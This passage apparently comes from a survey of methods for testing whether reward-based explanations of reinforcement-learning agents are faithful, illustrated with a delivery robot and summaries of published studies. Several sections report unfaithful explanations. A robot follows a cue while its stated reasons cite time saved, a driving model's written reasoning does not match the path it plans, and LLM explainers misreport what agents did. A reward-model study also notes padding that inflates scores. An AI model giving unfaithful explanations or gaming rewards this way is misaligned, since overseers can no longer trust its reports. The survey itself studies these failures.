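For the simulation check, the developer puts a simulator into the state in question, forces one action, lets the policy finish the trip and records the discounted rewards for each term. The developer repeats this many times and then does the same for the rejected action. Juozapaitis and colleagues could calculate exact deviations in CliffWorld because the grid is tiny. In larger tasks the averages contain sampling error, which is worst for rare and costly events. If near contacts occur independently of each other, the variance of their number equals its average. In squared points, that is $10^2 \times 0.3 = 30$ for the corridor and $10^2 \times 0.05 = 5$ for the ramp. After $n$ trips by each route, the standard error of the contribution is

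$$\sqrt{\frac{30+5}{n}}$$

With 100 trips by each route, the standard error is 0.59 points, so a measured contribution of −2.5 could reflect a true contribution anywhere from about −3.7 to −1.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes 3,500 trips by each route.

Measured returns can also explain why whole runs go well or badly. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action a trained agent picks and record the effect on the total reward. They fit a much simpler model with a single cause, a number computed from the run's states and actions. A second function computes how far each set of shifts moves that number. They fit the model so that it responds to shifts as much like the real system as possible. They prove that, for a class of systems with additive noise, an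 exact solution, if one exists, is unique apart from its scale and offset.

The method found faults that would not be visible in a total score. One agent was better at swinging a pendulum upright clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the fitted model indicated that more negative torque late in the run would help. In a simulation of a table-tennis robot, rewards tended to be lower when the arm swung forward too early or the ball bounced close to the net. Kekić and colleagues found that the results for ball position matched the places where the robot had missed 400 balls.

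These were ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. A developer could use the same procedure with one reward term's total as the target instead of the whole reward. But the procedure applies the shifts after the network has picked its action, so the results show which actions would have earned more but not why the network picked the ones it did.

### Taking the stated reason away

The delivery robot's explanation is that the corridor saves enough time to outweigh the extra near contacts. Suppose the developer fits the corridor with a slow automatic door that adds 4 minutes, so both routes now take 6 minutes. The corridor then scores −6 − 1 − 3 = −10, and the ramp scores −8.1. A robot that chose the corridor to save time should now take the ramp.

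The developer can also swap the colours of the two routes to separate the effect of colour from that of the floor. The table compares a robot that weighs up the routes with one that takes whichever one is blue.

| Corridor floor | Corridor door | Better route | Robot that weighs routes | Robot that follows blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Normal | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Blue | Slow | Ramp | Ramp | Corridor |
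| Grey | Normal | Corridor | Corridor | Ramp |
| Grey | Slow | Ramp | Ramp | Ramp |

In the ordinary building (top row), both robots take the corridor and earn the same rewards. Critics trained on either robot would give −2, −1 and −3 for the corridor, which add up to the correct total and match the simulator. The robot that follows blue therefore passes the sum check and the simulation check. It fails the situation test in the second row, where it still takes a corridor that no longer saves any time, so its explanation was objective-consistent but not faithful.

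Such a failure counts against the explanation only if the robot could have known about the delay, for example from a sign on the door. It also helps if slow doors and grey corridors both occurred in training, because a robot may behave oddly around anything unfamiliar. But the robot must not have encountered a slow door in a blue corridor before. If blue marked the better route throughout training, the two kinds of robot behave differently only when blue no longer marks the better route.

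A developer can learn more by changing the delay gradually. If the door adds $D$ minutes and the corridor has $n$ near contacts on average, the two routes are equally good when

$$D + 10n = 5.1$$

At 0.3 near contacts, the robot should switch to the ramp once the door adds 2.1 minutes, and at 0.4, once it adds 1.1 minutes. A robot that switches at these points behaves as if it traded ten minutes of lateness for one near contact. It is much less likely to do this by accident than to switch once. The developer should also test changes that ought to have no effect. For example, removing the difference in energy use still leaves the corridor 1.5 points ahead.

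Even a robot that passes all of these trials might not represent lateness, just as the Sokoban network usually takes the shorter route without representing the step penalty.

### Changes that alter too much

Few changes to a building affect only one metric. Closing the corridor to pedestrians, for example, removes the near contacts but also makes the trip faster. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention, meaning one that unintentionally changes other relevant things too. They contrast it with distortions, such as blurring part of an image, which change the pixels but not the state of the game. The game might never produce the distorted image, so the network's response may be meaningless. They preferred to alter the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. For the robot, the remedy is to remeasure every metric after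 the change and use the new values to work out the expected choice.

A study of language reward models illustrates the same problem with edits to text. These models score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores as the reward when they train it. In the study, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads two answers to the same question and names properties that might explain why one scored higher. To test a property, a second language model adds it to the lower-scored answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower that answer's score.

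The researchers sampled 300 pairs of answers and had their explainer name three properties for each pair. For one reward model, both edits had the expected effect for 48.44 per cent of the properties named by the best explainer, compared with 35.57 per cent for GPT-4o. The best explainer had been trained to pass this test using the results of earlier edits, and it scored 32.33 per cent before that training. Even after training, over half of its explanations failed in at least one direction.

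One example shows why it is useful to test the second direction, removing the property. A muddled answer to the question "Why can cattle fly?" implied that cattle have wings. The stated property was responding directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the score from 0.297 to 3.031, but this edit also made the answer clearer and more accurate, so the gain may have little to do with directness. Removing the property was a cleaner test because it kept the same conclusion and moved it to the end of a correct answer. The score fell from 7.062 to 5.750.

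He and colleagues explain a score rather than an action, so their success rates don't measure the faithfulness of reward-term explanations of agents. The two-way design still works for agents. The developer can take the time saving away from the corridor, and can also give it to the ramp. If a new lift cut the ramp trip to 2 minutes, the ramp would score −2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −4.1, and a robot that takes lateness into account should choose it over the corridor, which scores −6.

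### Searching every nearby situation

A developer may not think of changing the floor colour, so *STACHE* replaces the developer's guesses with an exhaustive search. It describes each state as a list of factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors plus the number of other factors that differ. The search starts from the state to be explained, tries every change of size one, and continues outwards from each state in which the agent still takes the same action. It returns the region in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes to the state that change the action.

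In the taxi game, a trained agent standing beside its passenger chose to pick the passenger up. The action stayed the same in only three states, which differed just in the passenger's destination. This makes sense, because the destination does not affect whether a pickup is possible. When the agent was driving towards a passenger, its choice to go south held in 125 states. A half-trained agent chose the wrong direction there, and any single change altered its action. In a second game, the search found a position where an agent moved forward but would have turned if it had stood one cell further up.

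The method treats the policy as a black box and uses only the action it takes in each state. Its results are therefore exact about the behaviour of any network, but they do not describe the computation behind it. The search needs states made of discrete factors, becomes slow when the region is large, and can include states that would never occur. For the delivery robot, it would show that changing the floor colour reverses the choice, but only if the developer had listed floor colour as a factor.

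### Agents that write down their reasons

Some agents produce written reasons before they act, which gives researchers something more direct to alter than the surroundings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* studies driving models that receive camera images, write a short chain of reasoning and then plan a path. Its causal condition for faithfulness can be written as a formula. For the last step $z_K$, it requires that

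$$p\left(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_K = z'),\, o,\, z_{<K}\right) = p(a \mid z')$$

where $a$ is the planned path, $o$ is the observation, $z_{<K}$ stands for the earlier steps, and "do" means that the researcher overwrites the step. Once the last step is fixed, nothing else the model saw or wrote may influence the path.

The researchers considered this condition impractical to train for, so they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether successive steps are consistent. It checks five links, such as whether the scene description fits the image and whether the path fits the stated manoeuvre. The researchers used the results as part of the reward for a driving model. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of this model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error of the model trained with Pinocchio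 was about 4 per cent higher. The checks measure whether the steps agree with each other, which does not prove that the explanations are faithful.

The Pinocchio study's closest approach to a causal test was a situation test, in which Gemini painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The path of the model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8 per cent) and its reasoning in 12 (18.2 per cent), but the two responded together, and for matching reasons, in only five (7.6 per cent). Alpamayo, a leading driving model, did so in three (4.6 per cent), but these numbers are too small to show that one model is better. The more informative result is that the reasoning did not provide a matching explanation in 16 of the 21 scenes where the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded. Gemini also judged the responses and had labelled Pinocchio's training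 data, so its errors could affect every stage.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, altered the reasoning itself. They studied Qwen3-8B, a language model, as an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. Neither figure alone measures the effect of the content, because this model speaks almost every time without any reasoning, so disturbing the format is enough to push it towards speaking. Mendi and Bent took the difference of 12.6 percentage points as the effect of the content, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved that many more of the original decisions.

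They also tried to train the model to depend more on its reasoning. The reward for a decision was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\mathrm{dep})$$

where $\mathrm{dep}$ is 1 if cutting off the reasoning would have changed the decision and 0 otherwise. Three training runs with this reward produced content effects of 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all below the 12.6 points of the untrained model. The probable reason is that the reward had no filler control. A model could earn the bonus by becoming sensitive to whether its reasoning was complete, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

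Both studies concern models that write text, and neither involves reward terms. Their percentages do not apply to an RDX, because a program computes it from critics and an agent trained with PPO never reads it. The formal condition still applies if the term values replace the written steps. The filler control is also useful for the delivery robot. If the robot takes the ramp after the developer installs the slow door, it may just be avoiding unfamiliar doors, so the developer should also try a door that looks the same but opens at normal speed.

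### Changing numbers inside the agent

The re-weighting test applies the formal condition to the term values. The developer multiplies one term value by a factor $k$ just before the agent compares its actions. For near contacts, the choice should change at $k = 1.84$, where the penalty reaches 18.4 points, the threshold for this choice. An agent trained with drQ takes the corridor at 1.8 and the ramp at 1.9. A PPO policy and a DQN trained on the total cannot pass, because neither chooses by term values. The test should cover only the decision being explained, because the term values are valid only if the policy for all later actions stays the same.

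For drQ, the program determines the test's outcome, so a pass mostly confirms that the developer has found the right numbers. A drQ robot would also pass if it predicted near contacts from the colour of the floor, or if its designer had counted slow climbing under the energy term.

An internal edit changes an earlier stage of the computation. A developer could train a probe, a simple model that reads the expected number of near contacts from the network's activity, and then edit that activity to raise the number. If the robot's policy uses the number as the explanation implies, raising it above 0.51 should send the robot up the ramp, while random edits of the same size should seldom do so.

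The best test uses an edit that should produce a particular new action. Bush and colleagues designed their Sokoban edits this way. They added the pattern for "the agent will never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long route. A switch to the long route is stronger evidence than a drop in the agent's score, because almost any damage to a network lowers the score.

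Two recent studies of agents with built-in concepts have weaker designs. The agent in *Prism* (2026) plays the board game Go and assigns every position to one of a set of learned concepts before it chooses a move. Researchers replaced the concept with five alternatives in each of 500 positions, and the move changed in 69.4 per cent of cases. This shows that the concepts affect the moves, but the figure counts any change, whether or not the new move suited the new concept. They also replaced the agent's moves with random ones wherever a given concept was active. Doing this for the most common concept, active in 33 per cent of positions, lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while doing it for another, active in 15.4 per cent, lowered it by 48.2 points. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. However, this test only shows which positions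 are critical and doesn't show what the concept contributes to the choice of move.

*Escaping Local Views* (2026) fixes single concepts at 0 or 1 in a team of agents that fights simulated battles. The unaltered team won every battle. With one of three concepts fixed, it won between 0 and 70 per cent of its battles, depending on the concept and the value. Each setting was tested in only ten battles, so seven wins are compatible with a true win rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. Both values did harm, so it is also unclear how much of the harm came from losing the concept's meaning and how much from the disruption of holding any signal constant.

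Finding a quantity in a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Mendi and Bent found that a probe could hardly predict the language model's decision until three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, but could do so almost perfectly at the end. By then the model had written out its explanation, and they warn that a probe for the model's reasons at that point may only be reading them back from that text. If a robot's policy and critic share some layers, a probe of those layers could also find a forecast of near contacts that only the critic uses. An edit to a quantity that leaves the action unchanged does not prove that the quantity is irrelevant, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

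### Retraining with a different reward

Another common experiment is to remove a reward term, retrain the agent and see whether it behaves differently. This tests how the term affects learning. Retraining produces a new network, unlike the tests above, which all examine or alter one finished network.

Retraining a robot without a reward term can show that the term affected what the robot learned, but not that the robot represents what the term measures. For example, the robot that follows blue takes the corridor because the simulator paints the faster route blue. Without the lateness term, the corridor scores −4 and the ramp −2.1, so a retrained robot should learn to take the ramp. If the simulator still paints the faster route blue, the new robot may have learned only to avoid blue. Removing the term would then have changed the robot's route even though neither robot represents lateness,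 so the developer couldn't conclude from the change that the original robot chose the corridor to save time.

Retraining is the right way to find out what a different reward would produce. A study by He and colleagues used retraining to check whether their explanations could help repair a reward model. They added properties that raised scores without improving the answers, such as padding, to worse answers, then trained the model to keep preferring the better ones. On a test of resistance to such tricks, one model's score rose from 70.22 to 77.84 per cent. The same amount of general training data raised it to 74.77 per cent, so about 3 points of the gain came from the targeted examples. This supports using the explanations to guide repairs, but it does not establish that each one correctly described a particular score.

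Chance also affects the result of retraining. Mendi and Bent trained their model three times with a reward for correct decisions alone, changing only the random seed. The content of the reasoning had an effect of +4.6 points in one run, −7.0 in another and +11.0 in the third. Each result was statistically significant when they treated the test conversations as the sample, even though the direction of the effect varied between runs. Similarly, a developer who retrains the delivery robot once without a reward term cannot tell whether a change in its behavior comes from removing the term or from chance. The developer needs to compare several runs with the old reward and several with the new one, and the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of trips.

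## Explanations written by language models

Because an RDX is a list of numbers and most people would rather read sentences, researchers have begun to use large language models to turn RDXs into prose. The prose is fluent whether or not the numbers support it, so a reader cannot tell which statements come from a calculation and which the language model added.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks why the delivery robot did not take the ramp. A typical system answers in five steps.

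| Step | What ordinary code does | What the language model can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Offers a fixed list of tools | The wrong tool, moment or alternative action |
| Find the reward terms | Reads weights and metrics from the reward's code | Names and boundaries of terms, if the model splits the code |
| Calculate the term values | Runs critics or a simulator, then subtracts | Nothing |
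| Build the prompt | Copies the numbers into a fixed text | Nothing yet, but any gap invites a guess in the next step |
| Write the answer | Nothing | Numbers, directions, causes and motives |

The prompt for the robot would contain the contributions of +4, +0.6 and −2.5 points, with the metrics and weights behind them. A language model could turn them into either of these sentences:

- "The corridor should save 4 minutes, worth 4 points, which outweighs the 2.5 points it loses through extra near contacts."
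- "The robot was anxious not to be late, so it put speed ahead of people's safety."

The numbers support the whole first sentence. The second sentence adds a motive that isn't in the numbers and misdescribes the reward, which penalises one near contact as heavily as ten minutes of lateness. The first sentence is still only objective-consistent, because it would be equally accurate for a robot that follows the blue floor.

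### TalkToAgent

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind. The system uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, in five roles, each with its own instructions. The Coordinator chooses a tool for the user's question, the Coder writes any program the tool needs, the Debugger suggests repairs, the Evaluator looks for programs that run but do the wrong thing, and the Explainer writes the answer.

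They tested it on a simulation of four connected water tanks. A trained agent sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one can disturb the other. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\left[100\,e_{1,t}^2 + 100\,e_{2,t}^2 + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the scaled distances of the two levels from their targets and $u$ is the scaled pump setting. The last term discourages abrupt changes.

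The agent learned only from the total reward. To recover the individual terms, the Coder takes the Python code of the reward function and a description of the tanks. It writes a new function that returns each term's reward separately, and gives each term a short name. If the new code crashes, the Debugger reads the error message and the Coder tries again. The system then simulates the trained policy from the state in question and records each term's reward at each step. This method requires a simulator but no extra critics.

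The Evaluator's instructions mention only alternative control policies, not reward functions. A developer could easily add a test that the new terms sum to the original reward at every step. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign, but not a questionable way of splitting the reward. The tank reward has three obvious parts, but in the robot's code the language model might have to decide whether slow climbing counts as lateness or energy, and that choice can change the main reason given for an action.

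Kim and colleagues measured how often the Coordinator picked the right type of explanation across 90 test questions. The table gives the percentage, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Model | With example questions | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7 | 85.0 |

The researchers also measured how often the system failed to write alternative policies. A user can ask, for example, what would happen if a simple on-off switch controlled the pumps. The system had up to ten attempts at each of ten such requests, and the researchers ran the whole set seven times. The Debugger substantially reduced both the number of attempts and the number of failures. Without it, the Coder often repeated the same error. Some programs ran but did not do what was requested, such as one that did not always turn a pump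 to its maximum when a tank was low. The Evaluator is also a language model, so a faulty program that it missed would have counted as a success.

Neither measurement covers how the reward is divided or whether the written answers are true. Kim and colleagues judged the answers qualitatively and found them accurate, but two of the answers they printed are less convincing.

In the first example, a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a moment when the second tank was far from its target. The answer was that the agent was prioritising that tank, because the tank's penalty started large and shrank quickly. But the reward weights both tanks equally. The penalty depends on the square of the error, so reducing a large error earns more than reducing a small one by the same amount. Reducing an error from 0.5 to 0.4 gains 9 points, while reducing one from 0.2 to 0.1 gains 3. The curves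 also cover only one course of action, so they cannot show what rewards the agent gave up by not acting differently.

In the second, a user asked about reversing the pump settings to stop the first tank's level from briefly moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report that the reversal immediately reduced this movement but worsened control of the second tank and of the system overall. The printed answer was right that the reversal was a bad choice, but wrong about the first tank. It left out the improvement and claimed that the reversal amplified the movement and destabilised both tanks.

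### A decision tree in the prompt

*TalkToAgent* gives the language model forecasts of what an action will lead to. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead gives it rules that imitate the agent's behaviour, and does not use the reward. The method trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state, to choose the same actions as the agent. For a given state, a program follows the tree to an action and writes the tests along this decision path into a prompt, which the language model uses to explain the action.

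Their main test was a simulated rescue in a 20-room building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers programmed the agents themselves, so they knew each agent's true strategy. "Rescue" agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, "search" agents explored every room first, and "fixed" agents followed a set route and ignored both. The researchers checked small samples of GPT-4's explanations by hand, typically 20 per figure. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that named the right strategy. In ambiguous states, the current move fits both rescuing and searching.

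| Agent | Decision path | Examples of past actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous state | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, ambiguous state | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, because one would expect rescuing in a rescue task. Providing the path largely corrected the strategy in the explanations, but not the details. For search agents heading for a distant goal, the explanations had the right strategy in 90 per cent of cases but the right destination in only 25 per cent.

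Providing the decision path also greatly reduced the number of invented facts. Providing examples of past actions sometimes led to more invented facts than providing no information about the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had no such information.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 university students to predict the agent's next move, before and after reading an explanation. Explanations based on the decision path led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, the bare text of the path, or explanations based on past actions. The odds ratios range from about 4 to 18, but the main text and the appendix list them for different comparisons, so the size of each advantage is uncertain. The students did not significantly prefer the path-based explanations to those based on past actions. In interviews, some said that the explanations based on past actions did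 not fit the agent's strategy but might fit another agent's, and accepted them anyway.

The students also marked statements they thought were false. The odds that they flagged an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invented fact, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented facts. The evidence for this is limited, because the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio of about 0.3 to 10, which includes quite good detection. However, the study also doesn't show that developers can rely on readers to check explanations.

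An explanation can also describe the tree correctly and still be wrong about the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's decision process. For example, a tree that never tests for colour could imitate the robot that follows the blue floor.

### Grading answers with a model checker

Checking explanations by hand is slow, and the results depend on who does it. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (August 2026) instead used a model checker to grade language models on ten types of question. A model checker is a program that takes a full mathematical description of a task and calculates exact facts about it, such as the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from a given state.

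| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? Must every successful run pass through here? |
| The actions in a state | Which is best? Which is worst? How do they all rank? |
| A group of states | Does it contain a state that every successful run must pass through? Does it contain a dead end? |
| Two states | Which is more promising? Which is safer? Which one must every successful run pass through? |

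The seven tasks included a slippery grid, the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and job scheduling. For each type of question, the system chose up to 20 cases that it rated as hard, for instance because only one of many actions was best. Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, scored 85 per cent on average. Gemma 4 31B scored 70 per cent, and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 43 per cent, which was below the 51 per cent for random answers. The hardest type of question was finding dead ends in a group of states, closely followed by naming the worst action.

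The marks must include credit for near misses, because random guesses averaged 0.54 on the probability question, where exact matches should be rare. In four of the tasks, every model scored exactly 0 or 1 on both the "more promising" and the "safer" question, which suggests that each question had only one case per task. If so, one answer could shift a model's average for that task by 10 to 14 points.

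Gross and Spieker regard passing the test as necessary for faithful explanations, because an explanation is made up of facts like these. This holds when the language model has to work out the facts itself, but if a program has already calculated that the corridor leads by 2.1 points, a model can report the figure correctly without being able to derive it. The test also covers the best possible behaviour rather than a particular agent's, so a perfect score would not show that an explanation describes how that agent chose.

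### Data or memory

Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle and 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. The puzzle may be easier, but it is also famous, and its solution probably appears many times in the model's training data. Lunar Lander is well known too, so an explanation that the rocket crashed because it tilted too far could come from the recorded flight or from general knowledge of the game.

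In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried to separate explanation from recall. They collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain them from the final part of each flight. They then repeated the request without the name of the game and with the description of the state reversed. GPT-5 graded all the answers, using a human-written explanation to judge correctness.

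Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1 when the game's identity was hidden. The answers from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 nevertheless became more concise and scored higher for helpfulness. The changes in correctness fit the idea that those two models had relied partly on memory and DeepSeek-R1 more on the data.

The differences were modest, GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as the others', and only one person checked the grades. Hiding the name also removes useful information, so a drop in correctness does not prove that a model had been relying on memorized material. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues also suspect that their disguise was not thorough enough to prevent such reliance. A developer could run a clearer test by keeping the familiar names and changing the numbers. If the ramp is now the faster route according to the prompt, but the explanation still gives saving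 time as a reason for taking the corridor, that claim did not come from the data.

### Training an explainer on a reader's predictions

A language model can also learn to write better explanations if its attempts are scored. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores an explanation by how well a reader can infer the agent's action from it. The explainer sees the situation but not the action, so it cannot simply restate what the agent did. Other language models act as the reader and rate how likely each possible action is after reading the explanation.

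Let $L(a \mid c, y_{\le k})$ be the reader's score for the agent's real action $a$, given the situation $c$ and the first $k$ sentences. Sentence $k$ then earns

$$r_k = L(a \mid c, y_{\le k}) - L(a \mid c, y_{\le k-1})$$

so a sentence pays if it makes the real action easier to guess. The complete explanation earns a further point if the reader's final guess is right. Because the readers' scores are noisy, Yang and colleagues train another network on them and take the rewards from its output.

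In a benchmark based on battles in the video game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76.4 per cent of the resulting explanations. The figure was 64.0 per cent when the readers' raw scores served as the reward and 58.2 per cent for an explainer trained only to imitate examples. Hiding every explicit mention of the action lowered the best result only to 74.3 per cent, so GPT-4o's accuracy did not depend only on explanations that stated the action. A test with 45 people used answers to maths problems instead of game actions. Participants predicted the answers correctly 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for the best rival method.

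None of these scores depends on how the agent reached its decision, because neither the explainer nor the reader has access to the agent's network. Suppose an explainer wrote that the delivery robot takes the corridor when the time saved outweighs the near contacts. In the ordinary building, readers would use this explanation to predict every trip correctly, and the explainer would get a perfect score even though the robot actually follows the blue floor.

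In the rescue simulation, GPT-4 sometimes predicted an agent's moves correctly for the wrong reasons. When given examples of past actions, it predicted 65 per cent of the next moves of agents on a fixed route because it had spotted a north-south pattern, but it never identified why the agents made those moves. When given the decision path, it recognised the strategy in 80 per cent of cases but predicted only 40 per cent of the moves. Predicting moves in changed surroundings would be a harder test, but establishing whether an explanation is faithful still requires tests of the agent itself.

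### Writing from weights and importances alone

A developer who wants a short prompt might give the language model just two numbers per reward term, its weight and its importance. For the robot's choice of the corridor, these could be the penalties per unit and the shares of all contributions:

| Reward term | Weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 1 per minute | 56% |
| Energy | 0.1 per Wh | 8% |
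| Near contacts | 10 per near contact | 35% |

The list does not show whether a term favoured the corridor or counted against it. Four combinations of signs are compatible with the robot choosing the corridor, and in two of them near contacts are a reason for taking it, so a language model has to guess. If it guesses from what a well-behaved robot would normally do, as GPT-4 did with the rescuers, it will write that the robot chose the corridor partly to keep away from people, even though the corridor has six times as many near contacts as the ramp.

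Given the signs, the metrics and the rejected action, the model no longer has to make that guess, but it can still misreport its input. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models the state, the agent's action and the importance of each input feature. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the explanations often contained reasoning errors. Repeated criticism and revision improved the explanations' agreement with the importances by an average of 17 per cent for larger models, and extra training improved it by 52 per cent for smaller ones.

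*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) compared the features that drove language models' decisions with the features their explanations emphasised. How closely the two matched was largely unrelated to the models' accuracy on the task. A more capable model therefore will not necessarily give more faithful explanations, so developers have to measure an explainer's agreement with its data directly.

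Fixed templates avoid most of these errors, but the students in Zhang and colleagues' study predicted the agent's behavior better from a language model's prose than from a template. A compromise is to let a program write the numerical statements and use the language model only to connect and simplify them. Another program can compare every number and direction in the text with the RDX before anyone reads it. That program cannot check a claim that the robot was anxious or put speed first, so the prompt should exclude such claims.

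## What people understand from reward explanations

Studies of reward explanations usually measure one or more of three outcomes: whether people can predict the agent's next action, whether they can state its priorities, and whether they are satisfied with the explanation or trust the agent. An explanation can improve one of these without changing the others.

Someone who has seen the delivery robot take the corridor every day can predict its next trip without knowing anything about its reward. Someone who knows that the reward penalizes one near contact as much as ten minutes of lateness still cannot predict the route without estimating the minutes and near contacts on each one. A visitor who has watched a clear video of the robot may feel well informed but be unable to predict its route or explain how its reward weighs near contacts against lateness.

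### Scoring a person's understanding

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose four tests of how well a person understands a reward. People describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several paths, or demonstrate the path they think is best. They intended the tests for an experiment on which reward explanations work best. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compares a broad range of reward explanation techniques.

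The score for the first two tests measures overlap. If $H$ contains the features a person names and the person's rankings of their weights, and $R$ contains the correct features and rankings, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

For the delivery robot, $R$ has six items: the three metrics and the three pairwise rankings of their weights. Suppose a person says that the robot considers lateness and near contacts and gives lateness the larger weight. Two of these three items are correct, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The ranking of the weights depends on their units. If lateness were in hours and energy in kilowatt-hours, the same answer would score 3/6, or 0.5. A question about weights therefore has to state the units.

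The score for a demonstrated path has a similar problem. With $\xi^*$ for the best path and $\xi^H$ for the person's path, it is

$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

This works only if the best path earns a positive total. The delivery robot's reward has only penalties, so a person who demonstrates the ramp would score 1 − 2.1/(−6) = 1.35, above the perfect score of 1. Adding 50 points for a completed delivery would change the score for the same mistake to 0.95. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst paths' totals would avoid both problems.

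### Describing an agent and predicting it

Reward bars show an agent's term values for each action, with one bar per reward term. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared them with saliency maps. The 124 participants at Oregon State University had never taken an AI course, but 78 per cent had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games.

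The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four surrounding objects at each decision. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its own side. Participants were split into four groups, which saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target, then saw the agent's choice with any explanation their group received. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

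The researchers gave full marks to descriptions that included four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The difference was about 23 marks out of 100, or 0.74 standard deviations, calculated from the variances in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than everyone else (p = 0.012). The corresponding advantage for saliency maps was about 0.31 standard deviations and not significant. Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they do not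 isolate the effect of either one.

Reward bars also helped some people notice a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent had learned with drSARSA, whose value estimates for each reward term include the effects of random exploration. It predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even when it attacked enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who had seen reward bars described this fault, and no other participants did.

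No explanation improved predictions consistently, and results varied greatly between decisions. Both groups that saw reward bars predicted best at the three decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was no other enemy, which surprised many participants. None of its six reward terms covered tanks, and the bars probably made that easier to see. At another decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

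### Recognising an agent's priorities

Reward bars were more consistently useful when people had to identify an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues ran two online studies, one with 127 participants and agents driving on a simulated motorway, the other with 159 participants and agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Participants said which of two reward terms an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them. Two groups saw reward bars with still images, and two saw short videos without bars. In each pair of groups, one saw decisive states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and the other saw states drawn at random from the agent's runs.

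The groups with reward bars were significantly more accurate in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only for people in the Ms. Pac-Man study who had no reward bars. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for two agents whose priorities were close. The driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The Ms. Pac-Man agent valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pills.

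| What participants saw | Driving agent | Ms. Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, videos | 18 | 12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS, videos | 26 | 30 |
| Random states, reward bars | 44 | 20 |
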